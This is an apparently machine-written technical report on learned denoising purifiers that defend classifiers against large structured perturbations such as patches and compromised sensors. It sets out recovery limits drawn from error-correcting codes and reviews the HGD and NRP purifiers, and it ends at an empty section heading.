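# Learned denoising defences against structured adversarial perturbations beyond small norm bounds

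## What a learned denoising defence is and why large corruptions are a problem for it

A learned denoising defence is a neural network, called a purifier, that repairs the input to another neural network. The protected network is usually a classifier, which gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "truck" or "dog" for a photograph, or "sitting" or "not sitting" for a batch of readings from a phone. Classifiers are often accurate on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can fool them with adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, describes these as samples that stay similar to an original while changing the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. The purifier processes every input, whether or not it has been tampered with, and outputs an estimate of the original.

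Researchers have mostly trained purifiers on attacks that change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Many attackers don't need their changes to be that small. Someone who sticks a printed patch on a road sign, or takes over two sensors out of ten, leaves most of the input unchanged but can change the rest arbitrarily. It is far from obvious that a purifier can undo such changes.

### Measuring a corruption

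Some notation helps. Let l stand for the clean features, the vector of numbers that the classifier should have received. These may be raw pixels or numbers that some earlier program computed from them. The attacker adds a perturbation e, so the vector that arrives is

h = l + e.

This covers replacement as well as addition, because an attacker who overwrites a 5 with a 900 has added 895. The defended system outputs f(P(h)), where P is the purifier and f is the classifier, and the defender hopes that P(h) is close to l.

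*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists the three usual measures of the size of a perturbation e. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ0 norm (loosely a norm) counts the entries that changed. For four readings, the perturbation e = (0, 3, 0, −4) has an ℓ∞ norm of 4, an ℓ2 norm of √(9 + 16) = 5, and an ℓ0 norm of 2. The perturbation e = (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) has an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.06, but an ℓ0 norm of 4 because every entry changed. Each perturbation is small by one measure and large by another, so a claim to defend against "small" perturbations means little unless it specifies the measure.

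A norm bound, written ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. For images, it usually limits the ℓ∞ norm and is given as a fraction of 255, the maximum on the usual pixel scale, so ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by at most 8 steps. A structured perturbation is limited in where it can occur, with no such bound on its values. It can corrupt only a few regions of an image or a few blocks, where a block is a group of features that the attacker either corrupts or leaves alone as a whole. A block is often everything sent by one agent, which is a device or party that supplies part of the input. The corruption pattern is the set of corrupted positions or blocks, regardless of their values.

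Attacks of this kind are common outside the laboratory. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) list about sixty physical attacks on vision systems in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, and many of them use patches or stickers. A defence is possible only if there is some limit on which parts of the image the attacker can change. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that any classifier should have zero robustness to unbounded distortion. An attacker who can rewrite the whole picture can replace it with a picture of something else. A defence against a structured attack has to rely on the part of the input that the attacker did not change.

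### The denoising autoencoder

Most purifiers are based on the denoising autoencoder, which Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* as a way to prepare deep networks for training. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the input into an internal code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a vector of the original size. In the simplest version, each part is one layer, consisting of a matrix multiplication, an added constant and a squashing function. To train the denoising kind, one damages a clean vector l to get h, passes h through the encoder and decoder, and measures how far the output is from l. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to shrink that distance over many examples. The comparison with l is important because an autoencoder that merely copied its input would reproduce the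 damage, leaving the distance as large as before.

Vincent and colleagues reason that a network can learn to repair damaged inputs because high-dimensional data such as images are redundant. The parts depend on one another, so a partial view should often be enough to recover the whole. In geometric terms, clean data lie near a thin surface (a manifold) inside the space of all possible vectors, damage pushes a point off it, and the network learns a map back. They also argue that the method is practical. Building a statistical model of the data and using it to infer the missing values usually takes a lot of computation for every new input, whereas a denoising autoencoder does the heavy computation during training and then repairs each input in a small, fixed number of steps.

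They set a fixed number of randomly chosen entries to zero rather than changing every pixel slightly, and describe this as "a large, non-additive, destruction of information". This is closer to a structured attack than most of what later purifiers trained on, but it is still milder than one, since the positions were random and the new value was always the same.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, used this idea as a defence. They trained an autoencoder to map attacked images of handwritten digits to the originals, and clean images to themselves. Placing the autoencoder in front of one small classifier cut the classifier's error rate on attacked digits from 99.9% to 2.3%, barely above its error rate on clean digits.

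Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as a single network. The attack succeeded again, and the typical change per pixel averaged only 0.049, compared with 0.084 for the classifier alone. By that measure, the defended system was easier to fool than the undefended one. They suggest that the autoencoder, which was trained without any information about the classification task, adds blind spots of its own.

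### Why not retrain the classifier?

The main alternative is adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. NIST counts it among the most promising defences, and a purifier must offer some advantage over it to be worth using.

Purifiers are attractive largely because they can protect a classifier without retraining it. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) notes that adversarial training against changes of at most 2/255 per pixel lowers the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, from 76% to 64% on clean ImageNet photographs. That is a large loss for protection against a very small attack. Adversarial training is also slow, because it requires computing new attacks throughout, and it protects only the model being trained. A purifier can go in front of a model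 that nobody is able or willing to modify. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) put a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier whose weights stayed fixed, and *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes independence from the downstream model as a main attraction of purification.

One purifier can serve several tasks. Naseer and colleagues placed theirs in front of Mask-RCNN, a network that finds objects in pictures. An attack of up to 16/255 per pixel reduced the network's average precision from 59.9 to 8.1, and the purifier brought it back to 50.3. However, the purifier also lowered average precision on clean images from 59.9 to 54.4.

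*NADD* (2026) describes withstanding new kinds of attack without retraining as a largely unsolved problem for adversarial training, and offers purification as a complement. This argument for purification seems weaker than the others, because a purifier that learned from examples of attacks could have the same trouble with attacks unlike those examples, even though it is a separate network.

### What the attacker knows

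Gu and Rigazio got opposite results from the same autoencoder because they tested it against two kinds of attacker. An oblivious attacker computes the attack against the classifier alone. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and targets the whole pipeline f(P(h)). The oblivious test is the easiest one a defence can face. Carlini and Wagner call it the zero-knowledge setting and treat a failure there as conclusive.

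The other common labels describe how much the attacker knows about the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the type of defence but not its weights.

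The term "white-box" needs careful reading in papers on purifiers. Liao and colleagues report results against white-box attacks and concede in a footnote that these should be called oblivious, because they used the classifier's weights but ignored the denoiser. Naseer and colleagues test an attacker who knows about the defence, but they give the attacker a substitute purifier trained with the same recipe, so the test is gray-box. The original purifier held up fairly well.

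Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet, a defence that combines an autoencoder with a detector for suspicious inputs. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, built attacks that fooled those, and tried the attacks on a copy of the defence they had not inspected. At least 99% succeeded. They also attacked the full pipeline of APE-GAN, another purifier, and succeeded every time. They explain that the purifier made the damage worse, increasing the attacked images' average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) later reported that MagNet has trouble even with attackers who don't know about the defence, when their attacks use a different measure of size.

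Adaptive attacks usually follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's error, but some purifiers make this gradient hard to compute. If the purifier has no usable gradient, the attacker runs it unchanged on the forward pass and substitutes the gradient of a similar, smoother function on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the purifier uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

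As of 2026, purifiers can still fail on the small perturbations they were designed for, as well as on large ones. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed attacks against one purifier and tried them on others that they had neither inspected nor queried. With changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers were paired with the same classifier, which presumably helped the attacker.

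### The doubt about large corruptions

*CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) states the problem most sharply. It considers agents, such as the sensors in a phone and a watch, that each send a block of features to a central computer, which combines the blocks and makes a prediction. An attacker controls some of the agents and can make them send anything. *CoPur*'s own defence solves an optimisation problem for each incoming vector. In explaining this choice, the paper considers and rejects the purifier of Naseer and colleagues.

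Liu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a learned purifier can handle a compromised sensor. First, Naseer and colleagues generated their training attacks under a small bound ε, but the errors from a compromised sensor have no such bound. This is correct, but another training method could drop the bound. The second reason is meant to apply to any training method. Any small fraction of the blocks may be corrupt, with any values, and Liu and colleagues find it "highly doubtful that one can learn a magic purifier network" that maps all those possibilities back to the true values.

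That sentence contains two doubts. The first is about the number of corruption patterns. There are only 120 possible patterns if three agents out of ten are corrupt, but about ten billion if ten out of fifty are. Naseer and colleagues trained on 25,000 images. With a training set that size, a network would have to handle nearly all the patterns without having seen them in training.

The second doubt is that an attacker can send larger corruptions than those used in training, and good behaviour on the training range doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside it. Liu and colleagues calculate the error for manifold projection, a related defence that moves the input to a nearby point on a model of clean data. When that model is a flat subspace, the error left after projection is the part of e that lies along the subspace, so it grows in proportion to e. This result doesn't carry over to a trained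 purifier, which need not behave like a flat projection. The doubt matters less for raw images, where pixel values have a fixed maximum, than for computed features, which may have no natural limit.

Either of these doubts can arise without the other. If the attacker always controls the same known sensor, there is only one pattern, but its values can be any size. A network that gives that sensor zero weight produces the same output whether the sensor sends 9 or 9 million, though the other sensors may not hold enough information to fill the gap. Vincent and colleagues, who zeroed pixels, had many patterns but only one replacement value. Their images had 784 pixels, and there are more than 10²² ways to choose even ten of those. Training on a random sample of patterns still produced useful features. This is only a hint that a defence can work despite a huge number of patterns, because they judged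 the features by how well they helped classification and did not set out to build a good repairer. In the hard case, where both problems occur together, the network must work out which blocks are bad from values that the attacker chose, and then keep those values from affecting the answer.

Liu and colleagues make their argument in a single paragraph and never test it. Their experiments compare CoPur with several other defences, including projection through an autoencoder trained on clean data, but not with a network trained to undo block corruption. The closest comparison is with a classifier that they retrained on attacks of unlimited size against one randomly chosen block at a time. Under a targeted attack on the phone-sensor data, it scored 0.0%, while the undefended classifier scored 40.4%. This suggests that training on random blocks may not be enough. But the retrained classifier only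 had to produce a label, not reconstruct the clean features, so the result is weak evidence of how a purifier with the same kind of training would perform.

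## Stating the attack and checking that recovery is possible at all

Some attacks destroy so much information that no purifier can repair the input, however large the network is. A defender can often find this out before training anything, but only with a precise description of which parts of the input the attacker can change and what values the attacker can put there.

*CertMask* (2025), a defence against patches on images, uses a formula that keeps these two choices apart. With l for the clean features and h for the received vector, it reads

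h = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ l.

Here r is a vector of zeros and ones that marks the changed positions, z holds the attacker's values, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The attacked input takes its values from z where r is 1 and from the clean input l where r is 0, so the perturbation is e = r ⊙ (z − l). In CertMask, the ones in r must form a rectangle of known size, anywhere in the image, and z can take any values. Other attacks can be described by changing the rules for r and z.

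### Four kinds of attack and how many patterns they allow

In dense small noise, r is 1 everywhere and each new value must stay within ε of the clean one. The corruption pattern is fixed, so the attacker chooses only the values. With scattered pixels, the attacker picks a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image and sets each to any legal value. A patch attacker can also use any legal value, but the changed pixels must form one contiguous region, such as the area under a sticker. An attacker who compromises agents replaces whole blocks, which can range in size from a few numbers to hundreds.

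| Attack | What can change | New values | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense small noise | every entry | within ε of the clean value | 1 |
| Scattered pixels | any 10 pixels of a 224 × 224 image | any legal pixel value | about 2.8 × 10⁴⁰ |
| One patch | a 32 × 32 square of a 224 × 224 image | any legal pixel value | 37,249 |
| A few compromised agents | 1 to 3 blocks out of 10 | anything | 175 |
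| Many compromised agents | 10 blocks out of 100 | anything | about 1.7 × 10¹³ |

The 175 patterns for ten agents are 10 single agents, 45 pairs and 120 triples. The patch has 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 possible positions in each direction, or 193² = 37,249 in total. If the 1,024 pixels didn't have to form a square, the number of patterns would have more than 2,000 digits.

Some structured attacks have few enough patterns to enumerate. The doubt that Liu and colleagues raise about a combinatorial number of patterns is serious when ten agents out of a hundred are attacked, but much less serious for the phone-and-watch data in their own experiments. That system has ten agents, so a purifier could be trained many times on every pattern of up to three attackers.

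Patches are easier still, because neighbouring positions overlap. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which defends by masking parts of the image, gives the example of a 24 × 24 mask, which could go in about 40,000 places, too many to test for every image. It instead slides a larger mask in bigger steps. A square mask of side m, moved s pixels at a time, completely covers any patch of side up to m − s + 1 in at least one of its positions. By this rule, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough for all 37,249 patch positions in the table. The advantage shrinks quickly if the attacker has more than one patch, since two patches can take about 694 million pairs of positions.

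Even a few thousand patterns can be manageable. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) simulated systems of up to 15 sensors with a third of them under attack. They ran a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy readings, on every set of sensors that might be free of attack. With 15 sensors there are 3,003 such sets. A more efficient search took about a tenth of the time of an exhaustive search.

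### Where blocks come from

Blocks can come from sensor fusion, in which a single owner combines readings from many devices. The ten agents in the phone-and-watch system are the phone's accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, the watch's accelerometer and compass, and sources for location, audio, phone state, surroundings and time of day. Each agent uses its own feature extractor to turn raw readings into a shorter vector, and sends only that vector to the central computer. The central computer therefore can't inspect the raw readings for signs of tampering.

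In vertical federated learning, the agents are separate organisations that hold different data about the same people and train a joint model without pooling their raw data. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that wants to detect card fraud by combining its transaction records with a payment provider's data on customers' behaviour and devices. A dishonest provider can send false features whenever the bank asks about a payment. In experiments on several datasets, this kind of attack cut accuracy by 34.49% on average, and the false features looked so much like normal ones that existing detectors did little better than guessing. An attacker who can make perturbations of any size can still choose small, plausible values, so a purifier that only checks for extreme values would miss this attack.

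Ownership also affects when an attack can begin. Liu and colleagues point out that the owner of a set of sensors can protect them during training, whereas an outside organisation may attack from the start. *Breaking Cross-View Associations* (Tasneem, 2026) reports that one malicious participant who corrupts training can significantly reduce the accuracy of the finished system. A purifier trained on that participant's data would learn "clean" features from corrupted examples. The recovery argument below assumes that the defender knows what clean features look like.

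*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) uses "collaborative inference" in a different sense from these. There it means one network split in two, with the early layers on a small device and the rest on a server. An attacker on the link between them can alter all the features at once, so the features are in effect a single block, with no untouched block left to repair it from.

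### False features, missing features, or both

Liu and colleagues consider three threats to a multi-agent system. Compromised agents may send false features, send nothing, or do a mix of the two, with some sending false features and the rest sending nothing. In the mixed case, the false and missing blocks together can't exceed a fixed share of the agents. Blocks can also go missing without an attacker, such as when a sensor breaks or loses its connection, or a user refuses access to the microphone.

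A missing block should be easier to handle than a false one, because the central computer knows which block is missing, but the loss can still do a lot of harm to an unprepared system. In *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2023) divided small photographs between two parties and trained a joint classifier. Its accuracy fell from 74.53% to 51.24% when one party left and its features were replaced with zeros. A model trained only on the remaining party's features reached 62.84%, so the joint model was making poor use of the information it still had. Liu and colleagues found that missing features alone were not a very effective attack, perhaps because their systems had four or ten agents rather than two.

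### Five sensors that report the same number

Five sensors that all report the same number, such as the temperature of one room, illustrate the limits of recovery. Each sensor is a block, and every clean vector has the form (t, t, t, t, t).

Suppose the room is at 20 degrees and the attacker controls two sensors. The central computer might receive (20, 20, 20, 900, −7) or, from a more careful attacker, (20, 20, 20, 35, 35). Either way, three sensors still report 20. At most two sensors report any other temperature, so it could be correct only if at least three sensors were corrupt. A defender who knows that at most two are corrupt can therefore rule it out. This holds for all 15 patterns of one or two corrupt sensors, and for false values of any size.

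An attacker who controls three of the five sensors can produce the readings (20, 20, 35, 35, 35). The room may be at 20 degrees with three false readings, or at 35 with two. A defender who must allow for three corrupt sensors cannot tell which is true. The majority reading is wrong here because the room is at 20, but choosing the minority reading would be wrong if the room were at 35.

Missing readings do less harm than false ones. If four of the five sensors give no reading, the fifth still gives the temperature, provided it is correct. If one sensor gives a false reading and two give none, two correct readings remain against one false reading. If two give false readings and one gives none, the correct and false readings are tied at two each.

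### The general limit

The same reasoning works for any set of clean vectors divided into blocks. Suppose the attacker controls q agents, and two different clean vectors, l and l′, differ in at most 2q blocks. We can split those blocks into two groups, A and B, of at most q blocks each, and build a received vector h that equals l′ on A and l everywhere else.

This h differs from l only in group A and from l′ only in group B, so an attacker can produce it when the truth is l by corrupting the agents in A, or when the truth is l′ by corrupting those in B. The purifier receives the same h in both cases, so a deterministic purifier gives the same output and is wrong in at least one of them. A random purifier does little better, because its probabilities of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1. More training data or computing power doesn't change this limit, which also applies to methods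 that involve no learning.

Suppose instead that every two clean vectors differ in more than 2q blocks. The true vector differs from h in at most q blocks. If another clean vector also differed from h in at most q blocks, the two clean vectors would differ in at most 2q blocks, which contradicts the assumption. So exactly one clean vector fits, and in principle a defender could find it by trying them all. If m blocks are missing and q are false, the same proof applies to the blocks that arrive, provided every two clean vectors differ in more than 2q + m blocks.

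For patches, the equivalent of 2q blocks is the area under two patches. If all the differences between two clean images fit under two patches of the permitted size, an attacker allowed one patch per image can make the images indistinguishable.

This argument doesn't depend on the size of the false values, so recovery is possible even when they are unbounded, provided there are enough honest blocks. That resolves part of the doubt about a "magic purifier", since a correct map from received vectors to clean ones exists whenever the condition holds. But a finite network may not be able to compute that map, and training may not find it. Particular methods can also have further requirements. CoPur's optimisation needs the differences between clean vectors to be spread evenly enough across the blocks.

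A classifier may need less than full recovery. If l and l′ have the same label, confusing them does no harm, so only pairs with different labels need to differ in more than 2q blocks. Suppose the last of the five sensors measures something unrelated, u, so clean vectors have the form (t, t, t, t, u). An attacker who controls that sensor can change u to anything, and nobody can restore it. Liu and colleagues warn of the same problem when two instances differ in only one block. But if the label depends only on the temperature, the other four sensors are enough to withstand one corrupt agent.

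### The link to error-correcting codes

Engineers have used this argument for decades to design error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message. A code is a list of permitted words, and its minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions in which two of them differ. The receiver can correct q errors exactly when 2q is less than d. It can also detect up to d − 1 errors, or fill in up to d − 1 symbols that it knows are missing. A purifier's clean vectors correspond to the permitted words, and each block counts as one symbol. But a defender usually can't choose a large minimum distance, as a code designer can, and has to accept whatever redundancy the sensors have.

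Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, study codes made of real numbers, where an error can be any size. A known matrix A turns a message f of n numbers into a longer vector Af of m numbers, and the receiver gets h = Af + e, where e is the error. Multiplying h by a matrix F with FA = 0 removes the message and leaves Fh = Fe. If two errors e and e′, each with at most q nonzero entries, fit this equation, then F(e − e′) = 0, and e − e′ has at most 2q nonzero entries. Recovery is therefore unique if every set of 2q columns of F is linearly independent. Here too, the condition limits the number of errors but not their size.

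Candes and Tao also show that recovery can fail when m = 2n. If half the entries of h come from one encoded message and half from another, both messages fit equally well. In their experiments with m = 2n, a practical algorithm recovered the message exactly with up to about 17% of the entries corrupt. The extra redundancy of m = 4n raised this to about 34%.

Control engineers reached the same condition for physical systems that change over time. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves it for linear systems in which the attacker controls a fixed set of s sensors. The system's state is uniquely recoverable exactly when the readings would still determine it after any 2s sensors were removed. The result holds however large the false readings are and however they vary. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction*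 (2015) extends the condition to a class of non-linear systems, which matters here because the features that networks produce rarely form a linear set.

The number of sensors alone doesn't determine how many corrupted ones a system can withstand. Five sensors that each report the whole answer can withstand two corrupted sensors. Mishra and colleagues also have an example with five sensors, but theirs needs two honest sensors to determine the state. Two different states can give the same reading at one sensor and different readings at the other four, so the minimum distance is 4. An attacker who controls two sensors can then produce readings that fit both states, so this system can withstand only one corrupted sensor.

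More generally, suppose that there are M blocks and that any k of them determine the clean vector. The system can then withstand (M − k)/2 corrupt agents, rounded down. The best case is k = 1, where every agent holds the same information, and even then the attacker must control fewer than half of the agents. With ten agents and three attackers, any four agents must determine what the other six should have sent. This is a strong requirement for sensors on a phone and a watch. It seems unlikely that location, time of day, phone state and light always determine an accelerometer's readings, though they may more often be enough to tell whether someone is sitting.

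For a bank with a single data provider, M is 2 and the tolerance is zero. Nothing guarantees that the bank can reconstruct the provider's features from its own, and if it could, it would have no reason to pay for them. Huang and colleagues use a protected part of the provider's hardware, with help from a coordinating server, to recompute a random sample of the answers, a defence that doesn't depend on redundancy. If the provider tampers with more than 5.4% of the answers, the audit detects this with 99.99% probability. It identifies a dishonest provider but doesn't repair the predictions already spoiled.

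### What to measure in a real system

Liu, Xie and colleagues remark in *RVFR*, a 2021 forerunner of CoPur, that vertical federated learning has "no clear redundancy among the agents". They look for redundancy in the dimension of the feature space. If a long vector depends on only a few underlying numbers, its blocks must contain overlapping information. A low dimension is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee recovery. For example, if five agents each hold one entry of (t, t, t, t, u), the vector depends on only two numbers, but u can't be recovered if the fifth agent is corrupted.

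A more direct test follows from the 2q condition. The defender sets q to the largest number of corrupt agents the system must survive, hides 2q blocks of clean data, and trains a model to predict them from the rest, or to predict the label if only the label matters. The defender repeats this for every choice of 2q blocks and records the worst error, because an attacker will choose the agents that suit the attack. With ten agents and q = 3, there are 210 choices, and one model trained with random blocks hidden could cover them all. With a hundred agents and q = 10, there are about 5 × 10²⁰, so the defender has to sample the choices and search for those with large errors.

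The predictor has to train with blocks hidden, because blanking out blocks and running the existing classifier makes a system look less redundant than it is. This happened with the two-party classifier that did worse than one party alone. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), a mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign raised an ordinary network's error to between 50% and 59%, because 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits. Training the same network on masked signs removed the failure, so the information needed to tell the signs apart was still there, presumably in the parts of the digits visible around the mask.

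Poor predictions could therefore mean that the blocks lack redundancy or that the predictor is weak. For firmer evidence that recovery is impossible, the defender can search the clean data for two examples with different labels that agree on M − 2q blocks. One such pair is enough to build a received vector that no purifier can handle reliably. Failing to find a pair is weaker evidence that recovery is possible, because the data are only a sample of the clean vectors that might occur.

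Real readings never agree exactly, so both tests need a tolerance. Suppose honest sensors in the five-sensor example can be off by up to half a degree, and the defender accepts any temperature within half a degree of at least three readings. With at most two corrupt sensors, at least one of those three readings is honest, so the accepted temperature is within one degree of the truth. The attacker can exploit the noise to cause a small error, but gains nothing by sending a reading of 9 million instead of 21. *Highly robust error correction by convex programming* reports a similar result for random linear codes twice as long as the message. With 15% of the entries arbitrarily wrong and small noise on all of them, the mean squared error was usually less than three times the ideal.

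The tolerance should be set from data recorded in working conditions. Yousefi and Debroy tested a detector that wrongly flagged 0.4% of clean inputs over a quiet link and 30.1% over a noisy one. A wide tolerance would avoid many of those false alarms, but it would also make more pairs of clean vectors count as the same in a given block. That lowers the number of corrupt agents the system can withstand, so the defender should run the redundancy tests at the tolerance the finished system will use.

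## Training a purifier on small bounded attacks

Even when an input has enough redundancy for recovery, the defender still needs a network to perform it. Defenders usually attack clean inputs within a small bound ε and train a network to turn each attacked input back into the clean one. Two early purifiers established this approach. Liao and colleagues published the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) in 2017, and Naseer and colleagues published the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) in 2020. Both are now outdated, and HGD has no robustness against an attacker who knows about it. But purifiers from 2025 and 2026 still follow much of the same approach, and the small bound affects other parts of it besides the choice of training attacks.

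### HGD: predicting the noise and subtracting it

Liao and colleagues started with 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 from each of 1,000 classes. They attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error:

h = l + ε · sign(∇J).

Here J is the classifier's error and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. For each photograph they drew ε at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. They also used versions of the attack that take two, four or eight steps. They applied seven combinations of attack and target network to the 30,000 photographs, which produced 210,000 attacked ones.

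Their first purifier was a convolutional autoencoder, which compresses the image into a small code and loses fine detail. They then tried a U-net, which adds direct connections from each encoder layer to the decoder layer at the same resolution. The U-net predicts the noise d rather than the whole clean image, and the purifier subtracts this noise from its input h to output P(h) = h − d.

Both networks were trained with a pixel loss, the absolute difference between P(h) and l. The table gives their results under oblivious attacks, along with those of the final version of the U-net.

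| Purifier | Pixel error at ε = 16 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, ε = 4 | Accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net, pixel loss | 0.0164 | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| U-net, loss on the classifier's outputs | not reported | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |

At ε = 16, the U-net with the pixel loss removed more than 60% of the pixel error, yet the classifier did slightly worse than with no purifier. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the U-net, but the classifier reached 36.7% accuracy on its output. At ε = 4, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%, even though its output was about twice as far from the clean image as the attacked image was (0.0359 against 0.0177).

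### Error amplification

Liao and colleagues attribute this to error amplification, in which a small error in the pixels grows as it passes through the classifier's layers. They measured how far each layer's response was from its response to the clean image. For images denoised by the pixel-trained U-net, the error was small at the input, but by the top layer it was close to that of the original attack and much larger than the error from random noise.

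What a purifier leaves of an attack can affect a classifier far more than random noise does. A simplified classifier might add up n pixel values using weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. An attack moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, so all n changes shift the total the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical effect is only √n times that of one change. The attack therefore shifts the total √n times as far as random noise, or about 388 times as far for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. If a purifier removes 80% of the attack, the rest still shifts the total about 78 times as far as random noise of size ε.

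Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested how much accuracy a real classifier recovers when part of a perturbation is removed. They had the clean originals, so they could remove an exact share of each perturbation without changing the underlying image. With ε = 8 and a one-step attack, removing 80% of the perturbation raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. Removing half had almost no effect. Removing only the fine-grained part or only the coarse part didn't help much either, although many defences assume that the fine detail causes the misclassification.

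A purifier that removes most of a dense attack may achieve very little. The autoencoder probably did better than the U-net because its narrow code couldn't preserve the attack's precise pattern, though the narrow code also reduced clean accuracy by 18 points.

Liao and colleagues' remedy was to change the loss. They ran the fixed classifier on both the clean and the purified image, and trained the U-net to reduce the difference

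|g(P(h)) − g(l)|,

where g gives the classifier's logits, the scores that it computes just before turning them into probabilities. Accuracy at ε = 16 rose from 13.8% to 69.2%, with almost no loss on clean images. A loss based on the true labels did better still on these attacks (73.2%) but slightly worse on clean images.

The new purifier's outputs had more pixel noise than the attacked images. Liao and colleagues conclude that it partly removes the attack and partly adds a perturbation of its own that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer. The same purifier also worked with a different network, raising a ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7% at ε = 16. A version trained on 750 of the classes reached 65.7% accuracy on attacked images from the other 250.

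A similar purifier won the NIPS 2017 defence competition, ahead of 106 other teams. For their entry, Liao and colleagues trained on 14 kinds of attack, all with ε = 16, and averaged the outputs of four protected classifiers.

### NRP: attacking features instead of labels

HGD needs a particular classifier to guide its training. Naseer and colleagues wanted a purifier that could protect any vision system, so they built a training attack, which they call self-supervised, that doesn't depend on a task or labels. The attack uses VGG, an image network trained on ImageNet, only to extract features.

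1. Add a little random noise to the clean image l to get a starting point h. Without the noise, h and l would have identical features and there would be no difference to increase.
2. Run h and l through VGG and measure how far apart their features are at a chosen layer.
3. Move every pixel of h by a fixed step κ in the direction that increases this distance.
4. Clip every pixel back into the range from l − ε to l + ε, then repeat from step 2.

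With ε = 16, a clean pixel of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. If a step takes it to 118, clipping brings it back to 116.

The purifier then learns to undo these attacks on crops from 25,000 photographs. Its loss has three parts:

L = 1 · L_feature + 0.01 · L_pixel + 0.005 · L_adversarial.

The feature loss is the same distance that the attack increased, but measured between the purified and clean images. The pixel loss compares their pixels directly. For the adversarial loss, a second network (the critic) learns to tell purified images from clean ones, and the purifier learns to produce images that the critic mistakes for clean ones, which restores fine texture. The feature loss matters most, because training didn't reach a useful result without it, while dropping the pixel loss did only slight harm.

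Naseer and colleagues also left out the skip connection, the direct path from input to output that restoration networks often have, because they worried it would carry the adversarial noise through to the output. HGD has such a path, since its output is the input minus a correction.

A strong attack succeeded 82.6% of the time against HGD and 31.9% of the time against NRP. The best earlier defence in that comparison was APE-GAN, at 74.5%, so the drop from 74.5% to 31.9% is a fairer measure of the improvement. The attack was computed on several ordinary classifiers at once, with adjustments that help it survive small shifts and resizing. On the easiest attack, computed in one step on a single classifier, HGD did slightly better than NRP (2.1% against 3.2%). HGD was weak against attacks unlike the ones it had trained on.

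The protected classifier had already been through adversarial training. Placing the NRP purifier in front of it raised its accuracy from 30.9% to 96.0% against perturbations of up to 16/255 from a separate attack network.

Another comparison kept the purifier and changed its training data. A version trained to remove Gaussian noise, which is random rather than adversarial, was ineffective against the shift-resistant attacks. Training on one-step attacks worked better, and training on the self-supervised attack worked best. The kind of corruption used in training therefore makes a large difference to what the purifier can undo, even within the same small bound.

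The paper also reports success at removing "structured noise", by which Naseer and colleagues mean a perturbation that looks like an image, such as faint shapes or textures from another picture laid over the photograph. It covers the whole photograph but changes each pixel by at most 16/255. In this report, "structured perturbation" means something different, such as a sticker or the effect of a compromised sensor.

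### What happened when attackers aimed at the whole pipeline

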